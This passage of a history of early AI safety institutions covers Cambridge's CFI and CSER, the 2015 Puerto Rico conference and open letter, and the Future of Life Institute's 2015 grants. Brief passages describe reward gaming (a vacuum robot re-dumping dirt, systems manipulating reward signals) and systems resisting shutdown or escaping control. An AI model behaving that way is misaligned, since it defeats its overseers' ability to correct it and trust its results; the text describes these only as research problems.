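In December 2015, three months after CSER's first researchers arrived, its founders and staff secured a much larger grant for a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years. The £1 million a year was roughly two and a half times FHI's annual budget in its first decade, but CFI had to share it among four universities. Price directed the new centre, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the Oxford branch, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley.

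The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop the proposal at CSER. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the new centre would have the safe long-term development of AI at its core, but a broader remit than CSER's interest in catastrophe and superintelligence. It would also study autonomous weapons, the responsible development of technology and different kinds of intelligence.

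This breadth probably helped to win the money. Two research councils had refused to fund a science of existential risk before Leverhulme paid many of the same people to study the future of intelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because AI was far more prominent by late 2015 and Leverhulme was explicitly looking for unusual ideas. But a panel could support the second proposal without first deciding whether AI might kill everyone. The wider subject also brought AI specialists into the leadership, whereas CSER's founders were a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer. A centre that studies autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence is also harder to accuse of neglecting present dangers.

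Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the centre's most important achievements would be to make this a subject where talented people could expect lasting careers. The grant would last ten years, which is long for research funding, and pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts across the partner universities. But these were junior positions, and anyone who held one would eventually need a permanent job elsewhere.

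The drawback was that AI safety had to share the money with other subjects. CFI opened in October 2016 and planned to recruit five postdocs in Cambridge, to start in April 2017. CSER's update lists four areas for them: technical AI safety, likely milestones in AI progress, policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. One CFI project examines whether AI systems could be agents or persons, and what that would mean for people's sense of themselves. These are serious philosophical questions, but an engineer would not learn from the answers how to make a system accept correction. No published breakdown shows how much of the £10 million went to safety.

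### How a university counts field-building

Britain's public funding bodies periodically assess the research of every university and use the results to distribute money. For the 2021 assessment, departments also had to submit case studies of their "impact", meaning effects outside academic research. Cambridge's philosophers submitted one about CSER, titled *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*. The university wrote it to promote its own work and earn a high score.

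Cambridge credited CSER with two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and more than 60 visitors. It supplemented these measures of activity with statements from people the centre had worked with. One came from the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had given CSER money and which Cambridge listed among the organisations CSER had influenced.

The rules did not let the university count effects on academic research, so the section on building a field lists think tanks, funders and research centres outside universities. Training doctoral students or persuading a journal to accept AI safety papers would do more to make the field an ordinary academic subject, but neither would have helped much in this part of the assessment.

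The claim about Parliament has the best support. A 2018 paper co-written by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, recommended an all-party group of MPs and peers to speak for future generations. CSER's researchers helped create one and ran its office for the first year, and the group's coordinator said it would not exist without their research. Cambridge also credited the centre with helping to inspire a draft Future Generations Bill.

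On AI, Cambridge relied mainly on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which CSER wrote with FHI and others. The report surveyed how criminals, governments and propagandists might use AI, and suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks before they publish. Early in 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of some results, and Cambridge presented this as a change of behaviour "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The delay was consistent with the report's suggestion, but OpenAI employees co-wrote the report, so the company may have been following its own staff's views. Cambridge's supporting statement came from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, not from OpenAI.

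In the document, the university credits CSER with work that Dasgupta, the centre's chair, did with the Vatican. He co-organised a workshop there in May 2014, then spoke to Pope Francis and urged him to talk about climate change. The workshop led to a report that partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. But Dasgupta had been a professor at Cambridge since 1992, and CSER had not yet hired any researchers when the workshop took place. The founders had used the reputations of established scholars like him to support the centre.

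Cambridge also had to fit an interdisciplinary centre into a system organised by discipline. It entered CSER under philosophy and wrote that the work of "CSER philosophers" had made all the selected impact possible. That claim is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of an economist's visit to the Vatican. In one of the six publications Cambridge submitted as evidence, Adrian Currie argues that existential risk research needs a particular kind of creativity, and that the incentives in most traditional sciences are badly suited to producing it.

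The case study is therefore weak evidence that CSER changed the world, but much better evidence of its position at Cambridge. By submitting the centre to a national assessment, the university treated it as an asset, although its founders had worried in 2012 that the subject looked flaky.

### A shared institute and a master's course

In November 2023 Cambridge brought both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The university's launch announcement said the worst outcomes of new technologies "could be existential", a word that had once needed an advisory board's backing to be respectable. The institute calls itself an "umbrella structure" in which each centre continues its own work. At Oxford a single faculty controlled FHI's appointments and could freeze them, whereas Cambridge first housed CSER in a research centre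 designed for work across the humanities and social sciences, then created an institute to bring it together with related centres.

The arrangement has not made CSER permanent. The Future of Life Institute gave it $1 million, which helped pay for a five-year director's post. The historian Matthew Connelly took the job in July 2023 and left for Columbia University after about a year and a half. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor one year initially, to allow time to argue for a permanent post. The permanent post would depend on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience.

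Teaching thus became a way for the centre to justify its place in the university. Cambridge advertised two fixed-term assistant professorships to lead the course, which was due to take its first students in October 2025. The university's advertisement, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, describes it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. Because students pay fees and need teachers, a course gives a university a continuing reason to employ staff. It also gives newcomers a way into the subject that did not exist when Leplen asked which fields were relevant. The course covers far more than AI, however, and a list of CSER's members includes an assistant professor in global risk who specialises in health security.

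The political scientist S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025. The investor Carl Feinberg, a friend of Rees, has since endowed a professorship of global risk at the centre with several million dollars. It is the first post at CSER that need not end when a grant runs out. Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization* quotes Rees calling the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", more than a decade after he helped to found the centre.

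CSER has also built up an AI team, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which it runs with CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved to lead it in about 2019. The team looks for neglected ways AI could cause harm, develops forecasting methods and studies how to govern the technology. CFI's position is less certain because its ten years of Leverhulme money, counted from its opening in October 2016, ended in autumn 2026. The plan in 2015 was to raise longer-lasting funds before then.

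## The Puerto Rico conference and open letter of January 2015

The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had used their reputations to support an unusual subject, but none of them was an AI researcher. In January 2015 the centre helped organise a meeting at which some of the best-known people in AI gave similar support to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had founded with four others in 2014, hosted about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. On 11 January FLI published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included leading AI researchers, whose colleagues had mostly avoided the subject.

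### A closed meeting

Tegmark wanted the participants to stop arguing about how worried they should be, and hoped they would agree on research projects that people could start right away. In a passage from his 2017 book, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*, he describes the aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working".

The organisers kept the conference secret until it was over, according to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. They invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Huw Price had argued that researchers avoid disreputable subjects to protect their reputations. The privacy of the weekend in San Juan let them take superintelligence seriously, or ridicule it, without being named in the press.

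The invitation also came partly from people within the AI field. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Francesca Rossi, president of the body that runs IJCAI, a major international AI conference. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, were members too.

The organisers left the most disputed subject until late in the programme. Economists and computer scientists spent Saturday afternoon on jobs and wages. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to hold questions about what such machines would do until the four o'clock session. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in that session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Eliezer Yudkowsky was on the panel. By then everyone had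 had two long afternoon breaks on the beach. Tegmark told the *New Yorker* that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that "people were ready to listen to each other" when Bostrom's session began.

The participants still disagreed about many things. Richard Sutton, a leading authority on reinforcement learning (training programs through rewards), gave a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes his conference talk. Sutton expected that such systems "will not be under our control". He thought that trying to enslave them would turn them into adversaries, and wanted social and legal arrangements for living alongside them. Stuart Russell, who also gave a talk, wanted to build systems whose goals matched people's own, though both could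 agree that somebody should start preparing.

### Four headings for technical research

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The signatories write that AI is progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge. They add that researchers have concentrated on techniques that can serve any purpose, and recommend more work on the purpose itself: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

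The specific proposals are in an attached document with the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted with help from about twenty other people. Some concern economics and law. For example, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths instead of thanks for the lives saved. The computer science proposals fall under four headings, each covering a problem in existing systems and a problem in much more capable ones.

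| Heading | What researchers need to work out | Existing systems | Far more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | How to prove that a system meets its formal requirements | Proving that the core of an operating system won't crash | Proving that a system stays safe when it rewrites itself |
| Validity | How to ensure that a system which meets its requirements has no unwanted effects | Stopping a robot vacuum from dumping dirt so that it can collect it again | Giving a system goals that match human values |
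| Security | How to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system | Detecting intruders | Containing a system that might itself attack |
| Control | How people can correct a system after it starts running | Handing a self-driving car back to its driver | Building a system that doesn't resist being switched off |

Programmers had already verified a complete operating-system kernel, seL4. AI systems are harder to verify because they act in surroundings that their designers only partly know. A proof about such a system therefore has the form

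if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

A system can do harm even if a proof of this kind is correct. Suppose φ is that the road is dry and the sensors work, and ψ is that a car stops before it reaches an obstacle. On an icy road φ is false, so the proof guarantees nothing. ψ can also be the wrong requirement, as in the vacuum cleaner example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the robot scores one point for each gram of dirt it collects, cleaning a floor with 100 grams on it earns 100 points. If the robot then empties its container onto the floor and cleans up again five times, its total rises to 600 points for the same clean floor. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor, but no theorem could have revealed this, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

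The vacuum cleaner has the same fault as Bostrom's paperclip factory, but on a scale familiar to programmers. For more capable systems, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and infers what they want. They warned that a very capable system trained on rewards might learn to manipulate the reward signal.

Verification also becomes harder if a system can improve itself. A natural safeguard would be to let it make a change only after proving that the new version is safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from straightforwardly proving that an equally powerful system is reliable. MIRI was already studying this problem, and the drafters cited its papers repeatedly. Under "control" they cited its work on corrigibility, which specialists in returning control of cars to human drivers might not otherwise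 have seen.

This was useful to a computer scientist who had finished *Superintelligence* without knowing what paper to write first. The short-term and long-term topics under each heading share a question but often need different methods. For example, proving that a kernel won't crash helps very little in working out what people value. The drafters mostly presented the long-term topics as open problems and didn't promise that existing techniques would extend to them.

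They also had to justify long-term research to people who thought human-level AI was improbable. They argued that a family insures its house without expecting a fire, and that a modest investment in safety is likewise justified if the chance of human-level AI isn't negligible. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely, but it would not persuade someone who thinks research today couldn't reduce the danger, because insurance pays out after a fire and failed research provides no such compensation.

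### The people who signed

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of publication, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included AAAI president Tom Dietterich, Rossi, Norvig and DeepMind's founders. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, also signed.

Several people with influence over what AI researchers could publish also signed the letter. Dan Roth edited the *Journal of AI Research*, Moshe Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, and Leslie Kaelbling had founded the main journal of machine learning. A doctoral student whose supervisor thought safety was science fiction could now point to eminent researchers who had called such research "important and timely", although signing didn't oblige anyone to accept a particular paper.

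Some signatories had been concerned for years. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had written on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb". Russell reported that senior researchers who had never publicly expressed concern were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were. If he was right, the letter made it easier for people to say publicly what they already thought.

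The total number of signatures is much less informative because anyone could sign. When AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including filmmakers and health-care professionals. The count has since passed 11,000.

### What a signature meant

Reporters and signatories immediately disagreed about what the letter meant. CNET's headline, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), suggested an emergency. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked such coverage and quoted two people who had been in San Juan. Selman, who had contributed to the letter, said one purpose was to calm the press. He said superintelligence was something one could worry about, "but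 it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought a few people might try to define the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

Musk had signed the same letter. In the week of its release, he announced his donation for research and spoke of outcomes from which human civilisation might not recover. Tilli (2015), an FHI researcher who had attended the conference, described the letter in *Slate* as a call for "a change in A.I. research priorities", which is much more than the few people Selman had mentioned.

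The Slate Star Codex post found less disagreement than one might expect. Sceptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, though they differed in which point they stressed. FLI reposted the comparison in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015). People who disagreed about the danger could still agree on what to do next, which explains how the organisers got so many signatures. But they could agree only because the next step was so small. A couple of bright people is far short of an academic field, and the letter did not commit its signatories to hiring or training any more.

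GiveWell, whose staff had attended the conference, could not tell how far the signatories supported research on losing control of advanced AI, but it thought either answer was a reason to prepare. If they did support it, experts were vouching for the problem. If they had signed without thinking about it, people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so, and somebody else needed to. Evidence can't favour the same conclusion whichever way it turns out, so the argument works only if the two answers bear on different questions. Real support would suggest that the danger was serious, while careless signing would suggest only that few people were checking.

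Later statements by some signatories support a narrow reading of the letter. In 2016 Oren Etzioni argued in print that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads people to dominate others. The document attached to the 2015 letter has a passage on instrumental convergence, which requires no such instinct. LeCun had either rejected that passage or not considered it important. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) records that by 2023 he was calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous".

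Hinton and Bengio moved the other way. They are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Opinions in 2023 can't prove what anyone believed in 2015, but signing the open letter evidently didn't commit the three to a shared view of the danger. The 2016 survey of AI researchers also suggests that support for safety research was broad but shallow.

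Bostrom saw a drawback to this breadth. Most researchers who had become interested in AI's effects on society were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons or driverless cars. He told the *New Yorker* he feared such concerns would "swallow up" the longer-term ones, though he also thought making his own subject part of a larger continuum might help.

### Whether the conference was a turning point

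Conn's *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015), written for FLI, claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. Nate Soares of MIRI called the conference the turning point and predicted that people would look back on it as the birthplace of alignment research. He had expected to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were many challenges ahead. CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre that housed CSER, suggested more cautiously that the conference and letter might make this "a pivotal moment".

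All of these witnesses had something to gain. Soares published his account the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser. Conn's figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers chose the guests. At least a dozen people in the conference photograph needed no persuading, because they worked for or had founded FHI, MIRI or CSER.

Interest had been growing well before the conference. DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. The same year, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article, which the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes. They asked whether people would just promise to leave the lights on if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades. FLI had been planning the conference for at least six months, so planning must have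 begun around the time *Superintelligence* appeared. In *From the New Yorker* (2015), the institute wrote that "increasing concerns" had led it to hold the meeting.

Progress in AI was probably changing more minds than any meeting could. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before a machine could describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a neural network that could write captions for photographs, such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio wasn't convinced that the program understood what it saw, but he went to San Juan and signed the letter. CRASSH also gave the speed of recent progress as the reason for holding the conference then.

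The AAAI panel had made a recommendation similar to the letter's in 2009, while playing down the radical outcomes. In 2015 the panel's two chairs helped to organise a meeting that included people who feared those outcomes, and signed a call for research alongside them. Musk's money then gave researchers a practical reason to do that research, and organisers of the big AI conferences began adding sessions on safety.

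The conference seems to have made existing interest public more than it created new interest. This was still valuable, because a professor's private change of mind didn't help students decide what to study. The interest also became public quickly, with a rush of applications for Musk's money within months.

### Later views

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and helped organise the conference, remembers it as positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he told Bloomberg Businessweek (2023). The magazine noted that the 2015 documents mentioned neither industrial-scale misinformation nor the risk that self-interested technology companies would dominate AI.

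In a remark quoted on the site Quotewise, Yudkowsky complains that a conference about the risk of AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he calls "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He doesn't name the conference, but he says he became disillusioned in 2015. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, were in San Juan. Sam Altman, another founder, was not, and the company wasn't announced until December, so the conference was at most one cause among several.

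The Future of Life Institute no longer relies on the broad wording that brought together the signatories of its 2015 open letter. That year, Slate Star Codex reported that both sceptics and believers in AI risk thought it idiotic to demand bans on AI research. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

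## The 2015 grants competition of the Future of Life Institute

The open letter of January 2015 called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" but offered no funding. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Before the end of the month FLI had issued a request for proposals, an open call for research projects to compete for funding. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the grants as the first set aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won awards.

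### From the call to the awards

FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's gift in this first round. The call, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, was open only to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, and excluded work meant to make AI more capable. Computer scientists could apply under the four headings of the document attached to the open letter: verification, validity, security and control. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

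The institute gave priority to research on keeping AI beneficial after it had far surpassed existing systems. But applicants could also propose work on a near-term problem if solving it was likely to be an important first step towards that goal. This opened the competition to people who had never thought about superintelligence. It also rewarded applicants who could describe their usual work as such a step.

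FLI wanted its grants to "complement, not supplement" ordinary funding. It warned that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), for DARPA, the US military's research agency, or for a company. But it also promised expert review similar to that of the big American funding agencies, so reviewers had to apply the agencies' standards of rigour to projects the agencies were unlikely to fund.

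The competition ran quickly:

1. By 1 March, applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Those proposing a whole research centre could write up to 1,000 words.
2. A panel screened these, and FLI planned to invite the best applicants to continue around 21 March.
3. By 17 May, the finalists sent a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, with a detailed budget and the names of three referees.
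4. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and in late June a panel met to rank them and adjust their budgets.
5. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, and most projects were due to start by September.

Krakovna's slides *AI risk* list 32 awards for research projects, one for a centre and four for conferences and education. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 16 reviewers and requests totalling $105 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, but the awards totalled only about 6% of the money requested. The average request was around $350,000 and the average award about $180,000.

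### Seven million dollars or six and a half

FLI has published several totals for the same 37 awards. In July 2015, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) gave the planned total as about $7 million over three years. FLI's annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to less. FLI's later record of the programme gives $6.5 million.

| Sum | What it represents |
|---|---|
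| $6,000,000 | Musk's money for the first round |
| $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's contribution |
| $7,186,000 | The two together |
| $6,704,830 | All 37 recommended awards, added up |
| $6.5 million | FLI's later record |

The $7 million appears to be the total available, since it almost exactly matches the two donations. FLI has not explained the $6.5 million figure, but most winners received their grants in yearly instalments, and later instalments depended on progress. The most likely explanation is that some grantees never received their full award. The best estimate of what FLI awarded in 2015 is therefore $6.7 million, and $6.5 million is probably close to what it paid out.

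FLI intended to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas proved most promising. In her slides, Krakovna mentioned a possible second round in 2017, and Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 mainly to help run another call for technical research. Governments have since funded such research on a larger scale. Britain's AI Security Institute launched an open call for alignment research in July 2025 and had raised £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants.

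### How the rules shaped the projects

Musk's donation came with a condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, and most wanted the same amount each year. These two facts fitted together badly. Suppose a project costs *c* in total and lasts *D* years. It uses *c*/*D* of each year's allowance while it runs and nothing afterwards, so the money it leaves idle in later years is

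(3/*D* − 1) × *c*.

A one-year project costing $200,000 would leave $400,000 unspent, and a two-year project with the same total cost would leave $100,000. FLI couldn't use the unspent money for another project starting in 2015, because that project would also need some of the first year's $2 million. FLI could spend everything only by committing all of the first year's money to three-year projects.

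Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such restriction and could pay for shorter projects. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, also helped rework about ten budgets to run over a longer period. But because of the way Musk's money reached FLI, even the three-year awards were paid as successive one-year grants. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their hiring and get their universities' approval. A professor could not be certain of funding a doctoral student to the end of a thesis.

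FLI's second rule limited overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, to 15%. A researcher with a $250,000 grant would therefore have at least $212,500 to spend. If the university kept a third instead, the researcher would need a grant of almost $319,000 to have as much. The cap meant that more of Musk's money went to research and less to universities' general costs. Some applicants did not know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate an exception with their institution.

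FLI also pushed budgets down. The call had invited requests of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 per project. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists that it expected "a much higher success rate" for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a further significant increase for those costing $100,000. It urged them to cut whatever they could. In the end, no research project received more than $342,727, half received less than $130,000, and ten received less than $100,000.

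Small grants let FLI support more people, but each paid for very little research. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her project's $49,310 would pay for one part-time researcher for a year, with a little left for workshops and a website.

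The competition offered professors at leading universities little in return for their effort. To win, they had to write a 15-page proposal on an unfamiliar topic and argue with their administration about overhead, for a grant that might not cover the cost of a student. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing for such reasons. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. GiveWell thought that budget pressure may have contributed to these withdrawals and may also help explain why deep learning was so poorly represented among the winners, but it never had the chance to ask the people who withdrew.

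Judging by the published summaries, only two of the funded projects focused on deep learning, and together they received about 2% of the money. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to study when an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong. Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest award, to investigate whether networks could learn moral concepts the way people do.

Small budgets were probably only part of the cause. The research priorities emphasised proofs, logic and formal models of decision-making, and some of the best-known people in deep learning thought safety research was premature. The omission mattered because the powerful systems of the following decade were neural networks.

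### An Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy

The largest award, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of all the money and went to Nick Bostrom for a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as joint recipients. Their proposal argued that governments had often made policy for powerful technologies only after they were in use, as with nuclear fission. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to carry out, so the centre would develop and test policies in advance.

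In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced two appointments to the centre. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* for *Futures*, would model the effects of different AI policies and organise a workshop on future scenarios. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, would study how a learning program behaves when its rewards become rare or stop because nobody is supervising it. The centre also supported Armstrong and Orseau's paper on interrupting robots, a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should publish their work openly, and a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb. All the publications that Kumar (2016) lists in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* have authors from FHI. In that account, Cambridge's main contribution is setting up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had its own much larger grant.

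The centre had mixed results when measured against its original goals. It had promised concrete policies, but about three years later its researcher Jade Leung told Kumar that the team still had no robust recommendations for the near term. Most of its work was deciding which questions to ask, which is normal for a new subject, though a donor who had read the proposal might have expected more.

The centre was more successful as the origin of GovAI, a nonprofit that now trains newcomers through fellowships and has alumni in governments and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre's staff helped Allan Dafoe set up a research group at Yale in 2016, and its main programme became the Governance of AI Program, which Dafoe and Bostrom directed. GovAI succeeded both groups and left Oxford in 2021. The immediate reason for leaving was that Dafoe had accepted a senior post at DeepMind and the university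 would not let him hold both jobs.

### From trading programs to human oversight

The other projects had little in common. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Michael Webb, at Stanford, received $76,318 to work out how taxes and subsidies should change as an economy becomes fully automated.

At the University of Michigan, Michael Wellman received $200,000 to study trading programs, which already dominated some financial markets and acted far too fast for a person to intervene. His team planned to simulate a market full of such programs, have each choose the strategy that earned the most against the others, and look for conditions in which one could exploit the rest or set off a panic. People who did not believe in superintelligence could still see the use of this work. It also addressed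 a danger that a proof about a single machine would miss, because a market can become unstable even when every program in it works as intended.

Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which included Jacob Steinhardt, received $255,160 to make machine learning systems more predictable. Ordinary training assumes that a system will meet conditions like those in its training data. Liang proposed instead to choose the model whose *worst* performance, over a whole family *F* of possible conditions, is best:

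choose *m* to minimise max over *c* in *F* of error(*m*, *c*).

Suppose one driving system makes mistakes in 1% of cases on clear days and 20% in snow, while another makes mistakes in 3% on clear days and 5% in snow. If they are trained and tested only on clear days, the first looks better. Under the rule above, the second is better because its worst error rate is 5% rather than 20%. But someone must decide in advance what belongs in *F*, and a system can still fail in conditions that nobody thought to include.

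The Stanford group therefore also worked on detecting failure. One of its papers described a language program that declines to answer unless every model consistent with its training examples gives the same answer. Another, by Steinhardt and Liang, gave a method for estimating how often a system errs in new conditions without knowing the right answers. The method works only if the input divides into parts that are independent once the right answer is fixed. Both papers appeared at major conferences in 2016.

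Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received only $50,000. He wanted a system to make the decisions its human operator would have made if involved in each one. The difficulty, Kumar (2016) writes in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, is that a person might need hours to judge a decision that a machine made in one second. Christiano's first solution was to have people judge only the decisions from which the system would learn most. For example, a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder for the first time might ask whether it should have done so, and apply the answer to later calls.

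This stops working when the machine understands the consequences better than the person judging it. Christiano proposed that people then use a less capable AI to help them evaluate a more capable one, which would in turn help them evaluate its successor. He worried that the systems might drift from what people wanted. If each step had a 98% chance of preserving people's wishes, and no later step repaired an error, ten steps would preserve them about 82% of the time.

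FLI's account of this project lists no papers, only three classes at a summer school for gifted high-school students, so the project would have ranked near the bottom by number of publications. TIME later called Christiano one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and left four years later to found the Alignment Research Center.

### Who stayed in the field

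Long Ouyang received $99,750 to study a related problem in ordinary programming. Some software writes a program from a few examples of what the user wants, but it tends to be literal. Asked for a word that starts with the letter "a", it might return just "a". Ouyang proposed using an idea from linguistics, that people choose their examples in order to be understood, to help the software work out what the user meant.

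Seven years later a Long Ouyang, very probably the same person, was the first author of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang and his colleagues further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on examples that people had written and on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 even when the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. Christiano and Leike were also authors, so two of the competition's grantees and one person hired with its money worked on the paper. By then Leike headed alignment research at OpenAI, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

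Other grantees stayed in the field too. Katja Grace kept surveying AI researchers, Owain Evans continued his research at FHI, and Stuart Russell, who received the largest grant for a research project ($342,727), soon founded a centre at Berkeley. But grantees who stayed are much easier to trace than, say, an economist or a roboticist who spent the money, wrote two papers and returned to an earlier interest.

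The successes also don't show that FLI's money changed the direction of anyone's work. Christiano was working on MIRI's problems by 2013, and Evans and Grace already worked for organisations concerned with advanced AI. The grants gave them time and perhaps some standing with colleagues, but they might have found the time anyway.

### Open Philanthropy's part in the competition

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start, partly because it hoped that being a prospective donor would give it a say in how FLI ran it. Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei's help. They concluded that $6 million would leave too many promising proposals unfunded, and around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least another $1 million.

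Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round otherwise. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. This is consistent with its contribution of $1,186,000, which is almost exactly eight times the average project grant. Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy judged from their reports that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

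Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions but critical of the process. Besides the confusion about overhead and budgets, some applicants couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible, and others were concerned about who sat on the panel. Open Philanthropy blamed the compressed timetable and the lack of advice from people who had run AI grants competitions before. FLI had also asked its reviewers how many first-round proposals were of high quality and passed their estimate on to Open Philanthropy, whose staff later read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. As a partner, FLI needed to share bad news, but it was also raising money at the time, which gave it a reason not to.

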